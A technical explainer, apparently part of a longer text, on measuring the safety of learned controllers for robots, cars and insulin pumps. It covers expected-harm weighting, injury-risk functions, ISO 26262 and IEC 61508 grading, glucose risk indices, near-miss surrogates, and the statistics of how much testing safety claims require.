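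Developers can keep most of the benefits of a single score if a controller that fails a gate is rejected whatever its score. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a release test of this kind for applications built on language models. The test calculates a weighted score, with published weights for different priorities such as low cost or low risk, but an application that violates its policies fails regardless of its score. The test also reports the Pareto frontier and any missing measurements. For a physical controller, the gates should cover the most serious outcomes, and the report should state the weight at which the ranking changes, such as 0.74 for the two delivery robots.

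This approach would change the decision about those robots. Both would fail a gate that allowed no strikes on people, and the operator would have no reason to calculate a score until one of them passed.

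## Severity and near misses: from violations to harm

A gate that allows no strikes on people rejects both delivery robots, but it doesn't show which one does less harm. Robot A had 60 contacts and Robot B had 10, and most of these contacts were only with a shelf. To compare the robots, the operator has to consider the severity of each contact as well as the number of contacts.

### Expected harm

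*Expected harm* combines frequency and severity:

expected harm = Σ fᵢ × sᵢ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of event type i, such as strikes on people per 1,000 episodes, and sᵢ is the average severity of one such event. To estimate fᵢ, we divide the number of events by the exposure, which in this example is the number of episodes. Estimating sᵢ requires evidence about what usually results from the event, and a common scale for harms as different as a scuffed shelf and a broken leg.

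Suppose a brush against a shelf has a severity of 1 and a strike on a person has a severity of k. Per 1,000 episodes, Robot A's expected harm is 58 + 2k and Robot B's is 4 + 6k.

| Severity of a strike (k) | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | **10** |
| 10 | 78 | **64** |
| 13.5 | 85 | 85 |
| 100 | **258** | 604 |

Robot B is safer if a strike counts less than 13.5 times as much as a brush, and Robot A is safer if it counts more. The break-even value depends on how exposure is measured. It is 10.6 per completed delivery and rises to 56 per hour of operation because Robot B takes twice as long over each episode.

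When injuries are too rare to count, engineers can estimate their frequency from a chain of more common events. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h:

injury rate = rate of the situation × P(dangerous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Each probability is conditional on the events before it. In one illustrative example, a car encounters a stopped vehicle sticking out into its lane once every 50 hours. If the car never reacted, it would always collide, and one collision in ten would be fatal, or 0.002 deaths per hour. To keep the rate below one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react at most once in two million such situations.

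As with composite scores, multiplying averages can mislead. Here the reason is that one factor, such as traffic speed, can affect several links in the chain. Suppose half of all dangerous situations occur in slow traffic, where 1% lead to a collision and 2% of collisions injure someone. The other half occur in fast traffic, where 9% lead to a collision and 50% of collisions injure someone. Multiplying the simple averages (5% and 26%) gives an injury in 1.3% of situations, but the true figure is 2.3%. Werling and colleagues recommend cautious estimates or separate calculations for such cases.

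*Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations* (Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues, 2024) applies the same sum to reinforcement learning. Its *Risk Indicator* for a state multiplies the cost of each failure state by the probability of reaching it within a few steps, then adds up the results. In the paper's grid world, an agent that starts next to the only failure state and moves at random has a probability of about 0.33 of reaching it within three steps. If that failure had a cost of 3, the risk would be about 1.

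A version without costs also served to limit exploration during training. When the indicator passed a threshold, the agent stopped choosing actions at random and moved towards safer states. In a simulation of guiding patients through a nuclear medicine department, a threshold of 0.33 prevented every failure during training, while a threshold of 0.5 only made failures rarer. The method requires a limited number of distinct states that the agent can fully observe, which rules out most robots with cameras. The designer also has to supply the costs.

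### Who sets the weights

Researchers usually choose the severity weights themselves, as with RT-Safe's safety score and CARLA's fixed coefficients.

Governments have published weights for use in cost-benefit analysis. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a minor injury at 0.3% of preventing a death, a moderate injury at 4.7% and a serious one at 10.5%. A moderate injury, such as a simple fracture, counts about 16 times as much as a minor one. Brushing a shelf injures nobody, so it should count less than a minor injury, and the ratio between a fracture and a brush should be even higher than 16. That is above 13.5, so Robot A would be the safer robot if every strike broke a bone. If most strikes only bumped someone's shin, the answer would be less clear.

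It is debatable whether injury, damage and discomfort belong on one scale. An operator with a fixed budget for padding, sensors and repairs has to trade them off, but if injury is given any finite weight, enough scuffed shelves can outweigh a broken leg. The operator pays for the shelves, but the broken leg is suffered by a worker who may never have agreed to that weighting.

Frequent, mild events can also dominate the total. If a robot startles workers ten times per episode and each scare counts as a hundredth of a brush, the scares add 100 points per 1,000 episodes, which is more than either robot's total at the break-even weight.

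Werling and colleagues avoid such weights by setting separate limits for light-or-worse injuries, severe-or-worse injuries and deaths. The automated system must have a lower rate than human drivers at every level, with a safety factor added. A system that reduced bruises but increased deaths would fail. A system that prevented five deaths but caused ten more light injuries would also fail, even though many people would consider it an improvement.

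### From impact speed to injury

An *injury-risk function* gives the probability of a particular injury at a given impact speed. Researchers usually fit these functions to crash records or to tests with dummies. Many use the *Abbreviated Injury Scale* (AIS), which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).

*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) quotes a widely used function for the probability that a pedestrian hit by a car dies:

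P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h. The underlying data cover 2,127 pedestrians involved in accidents in Germany between 1999 and 2007. The probability of death is 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8.3% at 50 km/h and 35% at 70 km/h. A controller that brakes from 70 to 50 km/h before hitting a pedestrian therefore cuts the risk of death by about three quarters, but its collision rate stays the same.

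The function also gives a 0.1% chance of death at 0 km/h. This results from the shape of the curve and is a reason not to apply the function to a warehouse robot.

The estimated risk depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. At 20 km/h, the function gives a 0.6% chance of death. A curve in *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), also based on German crash data, gives a chance of severe or fatal injury of more than 20% at that speed and almost 80% at 60 km/h. The two curves describe different kinds of crash as well as different outcomes, so a developer must choose one that matches the situation.

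Injury severity also depends on the person hit and the vehicle. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) lists the pedestrian's age and vehicle size, alongside impact speed, as the main influences. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) uses separate risk functions for pedestrians and cyclists, although risk rises with speed at almost the same rate in both.

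Sometimes the impact speed is unknown. *Will it stop?* (2026), a study of automatic braking, multiplies the probability that the brakes fail to prevent a collision by the probability of injury, assuming that the car hits the target at its initial speed. This assumption is cautious, but it means that braking too late to avoid a collision does not lower the estimated risk of injury, even if it reduces the impact speed.

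For the delivery robots, the most relevant evidence comes from Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*. They drove a mobility device into crash-test dummies. The device weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. When it hit an adult dummy's lower leg with the passenger aboard, the estimated probability of a broken shin was 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. The child dummy, representing a three- to five-year-old, had no significant risk of serious injury from direct impacts to the head or chest at 1.0 or 1.5 m/s. At 3.1 m/s, even without the passenger, the device had a 32% chance of causing a serious chest injury.

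Impact speed is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. If a robot moving at 1.5 m/s hits a worker who is walking towards it, the impact speed is about 3 m/s. If all strikes in the log happened at 1.5 m/s against people standing still, the expected number of broken shins, based on the adult figures, would be 0.3 for Robot A and 0.9 for Robot B. If Robot A's two strikes had impact speeds of 3.1 m/s and Robot B's six had impact speeds of 1.0 m/s, the expected number would be 0.66 for A and 0.46 for B. The log contains no impact speeds, so even the weight on a strike may need to differ between the robots.

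These estimates leave out falls. The adult dummy hit its head hard enough for a probable serious injury in one of three falls, and the child dummy did in 7 of 14. Paez-Granados and Billard could not estimate how often a real person would fall, because people, unlike dummies, can brace themselves. The adult dummy also represented an average-sized man. The two researchers cite evidence that women under 40 are 1.68 times as likely to break a shin as men of the same age, and that the risk is higher for people over 70.

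Their simulations suggest that a rubber surface could lower the head-injury index by up to 93% compared with hard nylon. Padding both delivery robots would therefore reduce harm without changing their violation rates.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It replaces exact numbers with classes. A report on automated lane centring by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reproduces its tables:

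| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
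| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. One method assigns severity using the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). It gives a hazard the most severe class for which the chance of injury exceeds 10%: S1 for any injury, S2 for AIS 3 or worse, and S3 for AIS 5 or worse.

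The three classes determine an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. When all three classes are 1 or higher, adding their numbers reproduces the table: 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. One step of severity therefore counts as much as one step of exposure or controllability.

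As a result, a potentially fatal hazard can get a low grade. If the situation is very rare and drivers can normally control it, the total is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, which requires only quality management. A hazard that causes light injuries totals 8, or ASIL B, if the situation is common and nobody can control it. NHTSA notes that a low grade does not make the hazard less severe.

Automation raises many ASIL grades because it removes the driver's ability to step in. An NHTSA report rated a sudden loss of lane centring ASIL B if the driver is attentive and ASIL D, the strictest level, if not. ISO 26262 had no clear guidance on controllability for highly automated cars, so the report assumed the worst controllability class for them.

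An ASIL grades a hazard and determines how carefully engineers must develop the parts that prevent it. It does not measure how safely a controller drives. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that covers this grading, applies only to malfunctions, not to the system's normal performance. If a neural network runs as programmed but steers towards a cyclist, the problem falls largely under a different standard, ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues found that this division works poorly for cars without constant driver supervision, because recognition errors and electronic faults can lead to the same crash.

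### Blood glucose

Too much insulin can lower blood glucose until a person becomes confused, has a seizure or loses consciousness, sometimes within an hour. Underdosing lets glucose rise, which mostly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, although a severe lack of insulin can become an emergency within hours.

The most common measure is *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It counts 69 and 30 mg/dL equally, even though 30 can be fatal, so researchers also report time below range and risk indices.

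In 1997, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia introduced a risk function for a glucose reading g in mg/dL:

f(g) = 1.509 × [(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381]

risk(g) = 10 × f(g)²

The risk is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and reaches 100 at 20 and at 600 mg/dL. A reading of 50 has a risk of 22.5, about the same as a reading of 250. A fall of 62 mg/dL from the safest value counts about as much as a rise of 138. Without this adjustment, high readings would dominate an average because glucose can rise much further than it can fall.

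The *low blood glucose index* averages the risk over all readings but counts the risk as zero for readings above 112.5 mg/dL. The *high blood glucose index* does the reverse. For readings of 50, 100, 180 and 250, the low index is (22.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 5.7 and the high index is (7.7 + 22.4) / 4 = 7.5. The *Magni risk function*, which some researchers use as a reward, has a similar form but reaches zero near 140 mg/dL, so it penalises low glucose more heavily.

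Some rewards for learned controllers are much cruder than Kovatchev's risk scale. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* assigns −1 to every glucose reading below 70 mg/dL and to every reading of 220 or more. On Kovatchev's scale, a reading of 30 has a risk of 59 and a reading of 220 has a risk of 16.

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* gives up to 1 point for each of the 288 steps in a simulated day. If glucose falls below 40 mg/dL, the controller loses 15 points and the simulation ends. A controller that earns full points for 280 steps and then triggers this penalty scores 265, higher than the 259 scored by one that averages 0.9 points per step all day and never endangers the patient. The researchers sensibly also report time in several glucose ranges and separate risk indices for low and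 high glucose.

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved these measures in simulation. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing*, a review, describes a controller that lowered median glycaemic risk from 8.34 to 4.24 and total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6, across 30 patients. The combined risk fell by about half while time with low glucose fell by more than 99%, so reporting only the combined risk would hide most of the improvement in low glucose, the more urgent danger.

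Averages can also hide patients in danger. In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that plans doses with a learned model of the patient. They separately tried using reinforcement learning to guide the search for doses. Across ten virtual patients, glucose was in range 77.6% of the time and below range 3.8%, which meets the usual clinical targets of more than 70% and less than 4%.

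For the worst-affected patients, however, time below range was 11.0%, or more than two and a half hours a day. When 5% of sensor readings were missing at random, this rose to 37.4%, or about nine hours a day. In the analysed run, the controller's safety layer changed every dose the planner proposed, so the results depended heavily on the programmed limits.

Some evidence suggests that glucose measures predict clinical events. Kovatchev and colleagues report that the low index typically explained 40% to 55% of the variation between patients in significant low-glucose episodes over the next three to six months. *Validation of Time in Range as an Outcome Measure for Diabetes Clinical Trials* (Beck, Bergenstal and colleagues, 2019) found that each 10-percentage-point drop in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease. Both results come from real patients, most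 of whom dosed their own insulin. A learned controller may cause low glucose in different ways, for example after a sensor fault, so the same index value could carry a different risk.

Another measure, the *glycemia risk index*, uses weights chosen to match how 330 clinicians ranked glucose recordings. It multiplies the percentage of time below 54 mg/dL by 3.0, from 54 to 70 by 2.4, above 250 by 1.6 and from 180 to 250 by 0.8, and adds the results. *Inter-Regional Center for Automated Insulin in Diabetes (CIRDIA) and Hospital-Based Approaches* used the index for real patients with automated pumps. In one group of 128, the share in the intermediate and high-risk zones fell from 79% to 21% in a year. This is a large improvement in glucose control, but a change of zone doesn't show how many emergencies were prevented.

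### Measuring near misses

Glucose readings are a surrogate measure of harm that is too rare or too slow to count directly. For moving machines, the usual surrogates describe how close the machine came to a collision.

*Time to collision*, which NAVSIM also checks, is the gap divided by the closing speed when a robot heads straight for an obstacle. If Robot A moves at 1.5 m/s toward a worker standing 0.9 m ahead, its time to collision is 0.6 seconds. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) notes that work on learned car-following uses time to collision as the safety metric.

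Time to collision does not capture some obvious dangers. A car one metre behind another at 100 km/h has an infinite time to collision as long as their speeds match, but it will crash if the front car brakes hard. Kumar and colleagues trained controllers that followed more closely than human drivers, which they counted as greater efficiency. Time to collision does not penalise that smaller gap while the speeds are equal, so they needed their separate tests with sudden braking, which the controllers passed.

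*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a worker leaves a crossing in the aisle 0.8 seconds before the robot reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Testers can measure it from a recording without predicting anyone's movements. But if the robot brakes hard, stops just short of the worker and waits, the value can be several seconds even though the encounter was dangerous.

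The *signed margin* shows by how much a controller keeps or breaks a formal rule. For a rule that the distance d to any obstacle must always be at least 0.25 m, it is

margin = minimum over time of (d − 0.25)

With a distance limit of 0.25 m, the forest drone has a margin of −0.05 m if it passes a trunk at 0.20 m and +0.05 m if it passes at 0.30 m. A violation count would treat the second flight the same as one that stayed ten metres away. When there are several rules, the usual method takes the smallest margin, so the result depends on the units. If the drone clears its distance limit by 0.05 m and flies 1 m/s below its speed limit, the smallest margin is the distance margin, 0.05. If distance is measured in centimetres, that margin becomes 5, and the speed margin of 1 is now the smallest. Designers therefore have to scale the margins, which requires another judgement about severity.

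### Do near misses predict crashes?

*Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed a study that fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors for about a year and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. It found a strong relationship between the frequencies of crashes and near crashes, and no evidence that the two had different causes. However, using near crashes to estimate risk led to underestimates of how much factors such as distraction increase the risk of a crash.

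*Extreme value methods* estimate the number of crashes from near misses alone. Analysts fit a statistical distribution to the closest encounters and extend it to the point of contact, where post-encroachment time reaches zero. Suppose a junction has 1,000 encounters a year below 1 second, and the number falls to a tenth each time the threshold drops by a quarter of a second. Extending this pattern to zero gives 1,000 / 10⁴ = 0.1 crashes a year. If the number fell only to a fifth each time, the estimate would be 1.6 crashes a year, 16 times as high. A small error in the shape of the distribution can therefore change the crash estimate greatly.

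*The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) tested the method on right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the range expected from past crash records. The uncertainty was large because the observation periods were short. A simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash counts. However, the estimates for the other five junctions fell outside the expected range, which makes the method doubtful as the only evidence for a junction.

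The method assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible when drivers misjudge a gap by varying amounts, but the assumption fails if some crashes have a different cause from the near misses. A robot whose camera cannot detect a worker in a reflective vest may keep a generous distance from everyone else and then hit that worker at full speed. Its record would contain few near misses to extrapolate from.

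Relationships between surrogates and collisions in human driving may also not hold for learned controllers. A controller that brakes quickly and consistently could pass close to people many times without hitting anyone, and one that responds with irregular delays could crash more often despite fewer close passes. Developers need to check a surrogate against collisions for the kind of controller they are testing, first in simulation and later in crash records from deployed fleets.

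### Agreement with human raters

Researchers can compare a score with people's opinions of the driving instead of with crashes. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Gao, Paulissen and colleagues (2020) compared QED, a driving score from 0 to 100 that they developed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, with the scores that human evaluators gave to 30 simulated drivers in six towns. QED covers staying in the centre of the lane, weaving, keeping to the speed limit and avoiding collisions.

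When the good drivers were easy to tell from the bad ones, QED had a correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, as high as the correlation between evaluators. In harder cases, the correlation was 0.84 in the 2021 version of the paper, compared with 0.78 between evaluators. QED therefore reproduces human opinion about as well as another person would, consistently and with little effort.

Even if a score agrees with human evaluators, drivers with higher scores may not injure fewer people. Evaluators can easily see a car weave, but they may not notice that it reacts 0.3 seconds late until someone steps into the road. If they all overlook the delay, they will agree with each other and with a score that ignores it. Their lower agreement in the hard cases also shows that people differ over which kinds of bad driving are worse, and setting severity weights requires that judgment.

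*DriveJudge* (2026) uses human judgement as the standard for driving metrics, testing them against human labels for 1,083 driving samples. That standard is reasonable for qualities such as smoothness or courtesy, where people's opinions are what matter. To test a safety score, researchers could instead rank QED's 30 drivers by expected injuries per kilometre, using recorded impact speeds and an injury-risk function, and compare that ranking with the drivers' scores.

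## How much testing a safety score needs

An injury-risk function converts strikes into expected injuries, but it doesn't account for uncertainty in the number of strikes. In 1,000 episodes each, Robot A struck two people and Robot B struck six. Another 1,000 episodes each could easily produce four strikes by Robot A and three by Robot B. The likely error in strike rates estimated from such counts depends mainly on the amount of testing.

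### The rule of three

Suppose a third robot completes n episodes without hitting anyone. If its true probability of a strike is p per episode and the episodes are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. A robot with a strike rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of no strikes in n trials.

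After 1,000 test episodes in which no one is hit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of hitting someone is 0.3% per episode. A fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day could therefore hit 30 people a day and still be consistent with the test results.

Many research results use far fewer episodes. Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL for 60 episodes per task, 20 for each of three training runs. Its average cost was 0.00 in 10 of the 26 tasks. Even if none of the 60 episodes in one of those tasks contained an unsafe step, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe episodes is 4.9%, or about one in 20.

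When failures occur, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 17 for ten. Robot B had ten contacts in 1,000 episodes, which put it exactly at the operator's 1% gate, but its true violation rate could be as high as 1.7%. With ten contacts, it would need about 1,700 episodes to establish a rate below 1%.

The rule assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble actual use. A thousand runs down the same empty aisle provide little more information than one.

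### Hourly targets in IEC 61508

For a machine that runs continuously, the same bound applies to hours of operation. If the machine runs for T hours without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that it meets a target of one dangerous failure in ten million hours therefore takes about thirty million hours without a dangerous failure.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets this kind of target. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SIL), each with a limit on dangerous failures. Schneider Electric, in *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, explains that the hourly limit applies to the whole safety system, so good individual components are not enough. Functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, have limits per demand instead. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists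 these limits. The table also shows how much failure-free testing the rule of three would require.

| Level | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

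The robot steers all the time, so the hourly limits apply, and 1,000 clean deliveries can't be counted as 1,000 clean demands to show that it meets SIL 2. A thousand two-minute episodes last 33 hours, which gives an upper bound of 0.09 failures per hour, about 9,000 times the limit for SIL 1. One robot running day and night would need about 3,400 years to reach thirty million hours, and 1,000 robots would need 3.4 years.

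A controller also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were exactly at the limit, it would pass only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the limit.

The numerical limits in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. For software, the standard mainly prescribes how engineers should develop and check it. A network that has learned to steer the wrong way in a certain situation may do so whenever that situation arises, so its failure rate depends on where people use it. The limits are a useful yardstick for learned controllers, but a long test without failures would not be enough to certify one.

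ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, uses the same calculation for test drives. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the distance to drive without any hazardous behaviour is

distance = −ln(α) / A

where A is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre and α is the accepted probability of passing a system whose rate is exactly A. With α = 5%, −ln(α) is 3.0.

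The same paper warns against extending a test after a bad result. Suppose a car has one failure within the planned distance of 3.0/A, and the developer then continues to 4.7/A, the distance required for a test that allows one failure. Either test alone would pass a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit 5% of the time. If the developer can switch from the first test to the second after a failure, that chance rises to 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again.

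### Mileage calculations and what fleets have driven

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. The report calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three different claims about deaths, injuries and crashes:

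| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. In the second row, the relative uncertainty of a count x is about 1.96/√x. Reaching 0.2 takes 96 observed deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row is the mileage at which a fleet that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of showing it. A fleet only 5% better would need 215 billion miles for the same chance.

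Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing self-driving cars.

The number of years depends heavily on the assumed fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion among system-safety specialists, one contributor accepted the mileage but asked why there should be only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years.

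Deployed fleets have since made some of these comparisons possible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads, a reduction of 95%. That works out to about 3 such crashes instead of 58. An exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be only about 15% of the human figure.

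More common outcomes could be measured much earlier. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo's researchers that had already found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury at 7.1 million miles. An independent study of about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that the cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

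Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) concluded that Waymo's mileage at the time was too low to support claims about fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's first threshold. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways.

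The fleet's record applies to the conditions in which the cars drove. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also collected most of this evidence after it began carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could establish beforehand. If the driving software changes, the miles no longer come from a single controller, and the earlier miles count towards the new version only if it is at least as safe as the old one.

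### Two strikes against six

The delivery robots' log is tiny by comparison. Suppose both robots have the same true strike rate per episode. Each of the eight strikes is then equally likely to involve either robot, as in eight tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as two and six is

2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 2⁸ = 74/256 = 0.29

where 1, 8 and 28 are the numbers of ways in which Robot A could account for none, one or two of the eight strikes. The factor of 2 covers the cases in which Robot B has the smaller share. Chance alone would therefore produce such a split more than a quarter of the time.

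The evidence is even weaker when comparing strikes per hour of operation. Robot B ran for twice as long, so if both robots had the same hourly strike rate, B would account for two thirds of the strikes on average, and would have a 47% chance of accounting for six or more of the eight.

A probability of 0.29 is no evidence that the robots are equally safe. The 95% interval for the ratio of their strike rates per episode runs from about 0.5 to 30, so Robot B could be half as likely as Robot A to hit someone or 30 times as likely. If the true rates are two and six per 1,000 episodes, testing each robot for about 3,900 episodes would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

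The same calculation for all contacts, 60 against 10, gives a probability below one in a billion. The operator can be almost certain that Robot A touches things more often, unless many of its contacts had a single cause, such as one badly placed shelf. But the difference in strikes on people, which matters more for injuries, could easily be due to chance.

### Variation between training runs

These calculations treat each controller as fixed. However, training the same algorithm again with different random numbers produces a different network, which may be more or less safe. If a researcher trains m controllers and tests each for n episodes, the variance of the overall average is

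σ_run² / m + σ_ep² / (m × n)

Here σ_run is the standard deviation of the controllers' true averages, and σ_ep is the standard deviation across one controller's episodes. Running more episodes reduces only the second term. With three training runs, the first term stays the same whether each controller drives 20 episodes or 20,000.

The results of Keswani and colleagues show how large the first term can be. The algorithm LSPC counted as safe with a swimming robot and a hopping robot even though one of its three controllers exceeded the limit on each task, as happened with FOCAL in the car navigation task. The spread of the results implies that the unsafe controller had a normalised cost of about 1.9 with the swimming robot and 1.35 with the hopping robot.

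The risk to people who work near a deployed robot depends on how its particular controller behaves from episode to episode. If 60 clean episodes are split evenly across three training runs, only 20 of them test that controller, and the bound rises from 4.9% to 13.9%. A large fleet doesn't average out differences between training runs if every robot carries the same network.

Variation between training runs matters to a developer who is choosing an algorithm or who will retrain the controller for every update. Each retraining could be the one in three that produces a bad controller.

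When a developer tests several controllers and deploys the one with the best score, that score tends to overstate the controller's safety. Suppose ten controllers all have a true violation rate of 5% and each drives 20 test episodes. The probability that a given controller has no violations is 36%, and the probability that at least one of the ten has none is 99%. The developer would then deploy a controller with a perfect score that is no safer than the others. Scoring the chosen controller only on new episodes removes this bias.

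*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Guadarrama and colleagues, 2020) proposes metrics that separate these sources of variation. The metrics measure variability and risk, both during training and for a fixed policy afterwards, and the paper provides statistical tests for comparing algorithms. The fixed-policy metrics are the relevant ones for people near the robot.

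Researchers often calculate intervals for an algorithm's average with the *bootstrap*. They draw many random samples from their training runs, allowing repeats, calculate the average of each sample, and report the range that contains 95% of these averages. Three runs allow only ten combinations. If none of the three had a violation, every combination gives zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which is far too optimistic. The rule of three avoids this error for a single controller.

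Another common choice is the *interquartile mean*, which averages only the middle half of the results. This makes comparisons between algorithms less sensitive to one unusual training run, but it is a problem for safety because that run may have produced a controller that injures someone.

### Importance sampling

When ordinary testing would take centuries, developers can use simulation to make rare failures more frequent. With *importance sampling*, they simulate dangerous situations far more often than these occur in reality and give each resulting failure less weight:

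estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ failureᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

N is the number of simulated episodes, and failureᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is the probability of scenario xᵢ in actual use, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulation. The sepsis researchers used the same kind of weight to correct for doses that doctors had already chosen, whereas here the testers can choose q.

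Suppose a worker steps out right in front of a robot in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, the robot hits the worker in 20% of those cases, and it never hits anyone otherwise. The true strike rate is 2 per 100,000 episodes. Estimating it to within 20% by ordinary simulation requires about 96 strikes, or 4.8 million episodes. If a worker steps out in half of the simulated episodes instead, 1,000 episodes produce about 100 strikes. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

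100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002

This is the correct rate, with about the same precision, from 4,800 times fewer episodes.

The estimate is unbiased only if p is correct. If workers actually step out once in 1,000 episodes, the true strike rate is ten times higher than the estimate, and more simulation will not correct the error. The method can also miss failures that testers did not make more frequent. If the robot also fails to detect reflective vests, 1,000 episodes may contain no worker who wears one, and the result will look precise but be too low.

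### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling works best when testers already know roughly which conditions are dangerous. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for those conditions. A second learning program controls conditions such as how a worker walks and how much noise the robot's scanner produces. It receives a large reward if the robot hits the worker and a smaller one for near misses. At every step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose is added to its reward, which penalises less likely disturbances more. The search therefore favours the most probable ways to make the robot fail.

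Suppose the robot hits a worker if its scanner loses three readings in a row, each with an independent probability of 1 in 100. It also hits a worker who makes a sudden leap, which has a probability of 1 in a billion. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities are −13.8 and −20.7, so the program ranks the scanner failure higher, as it is 1,000 times as likely. An engineer can then fix the scanner or make the robot stop when readings are missing.

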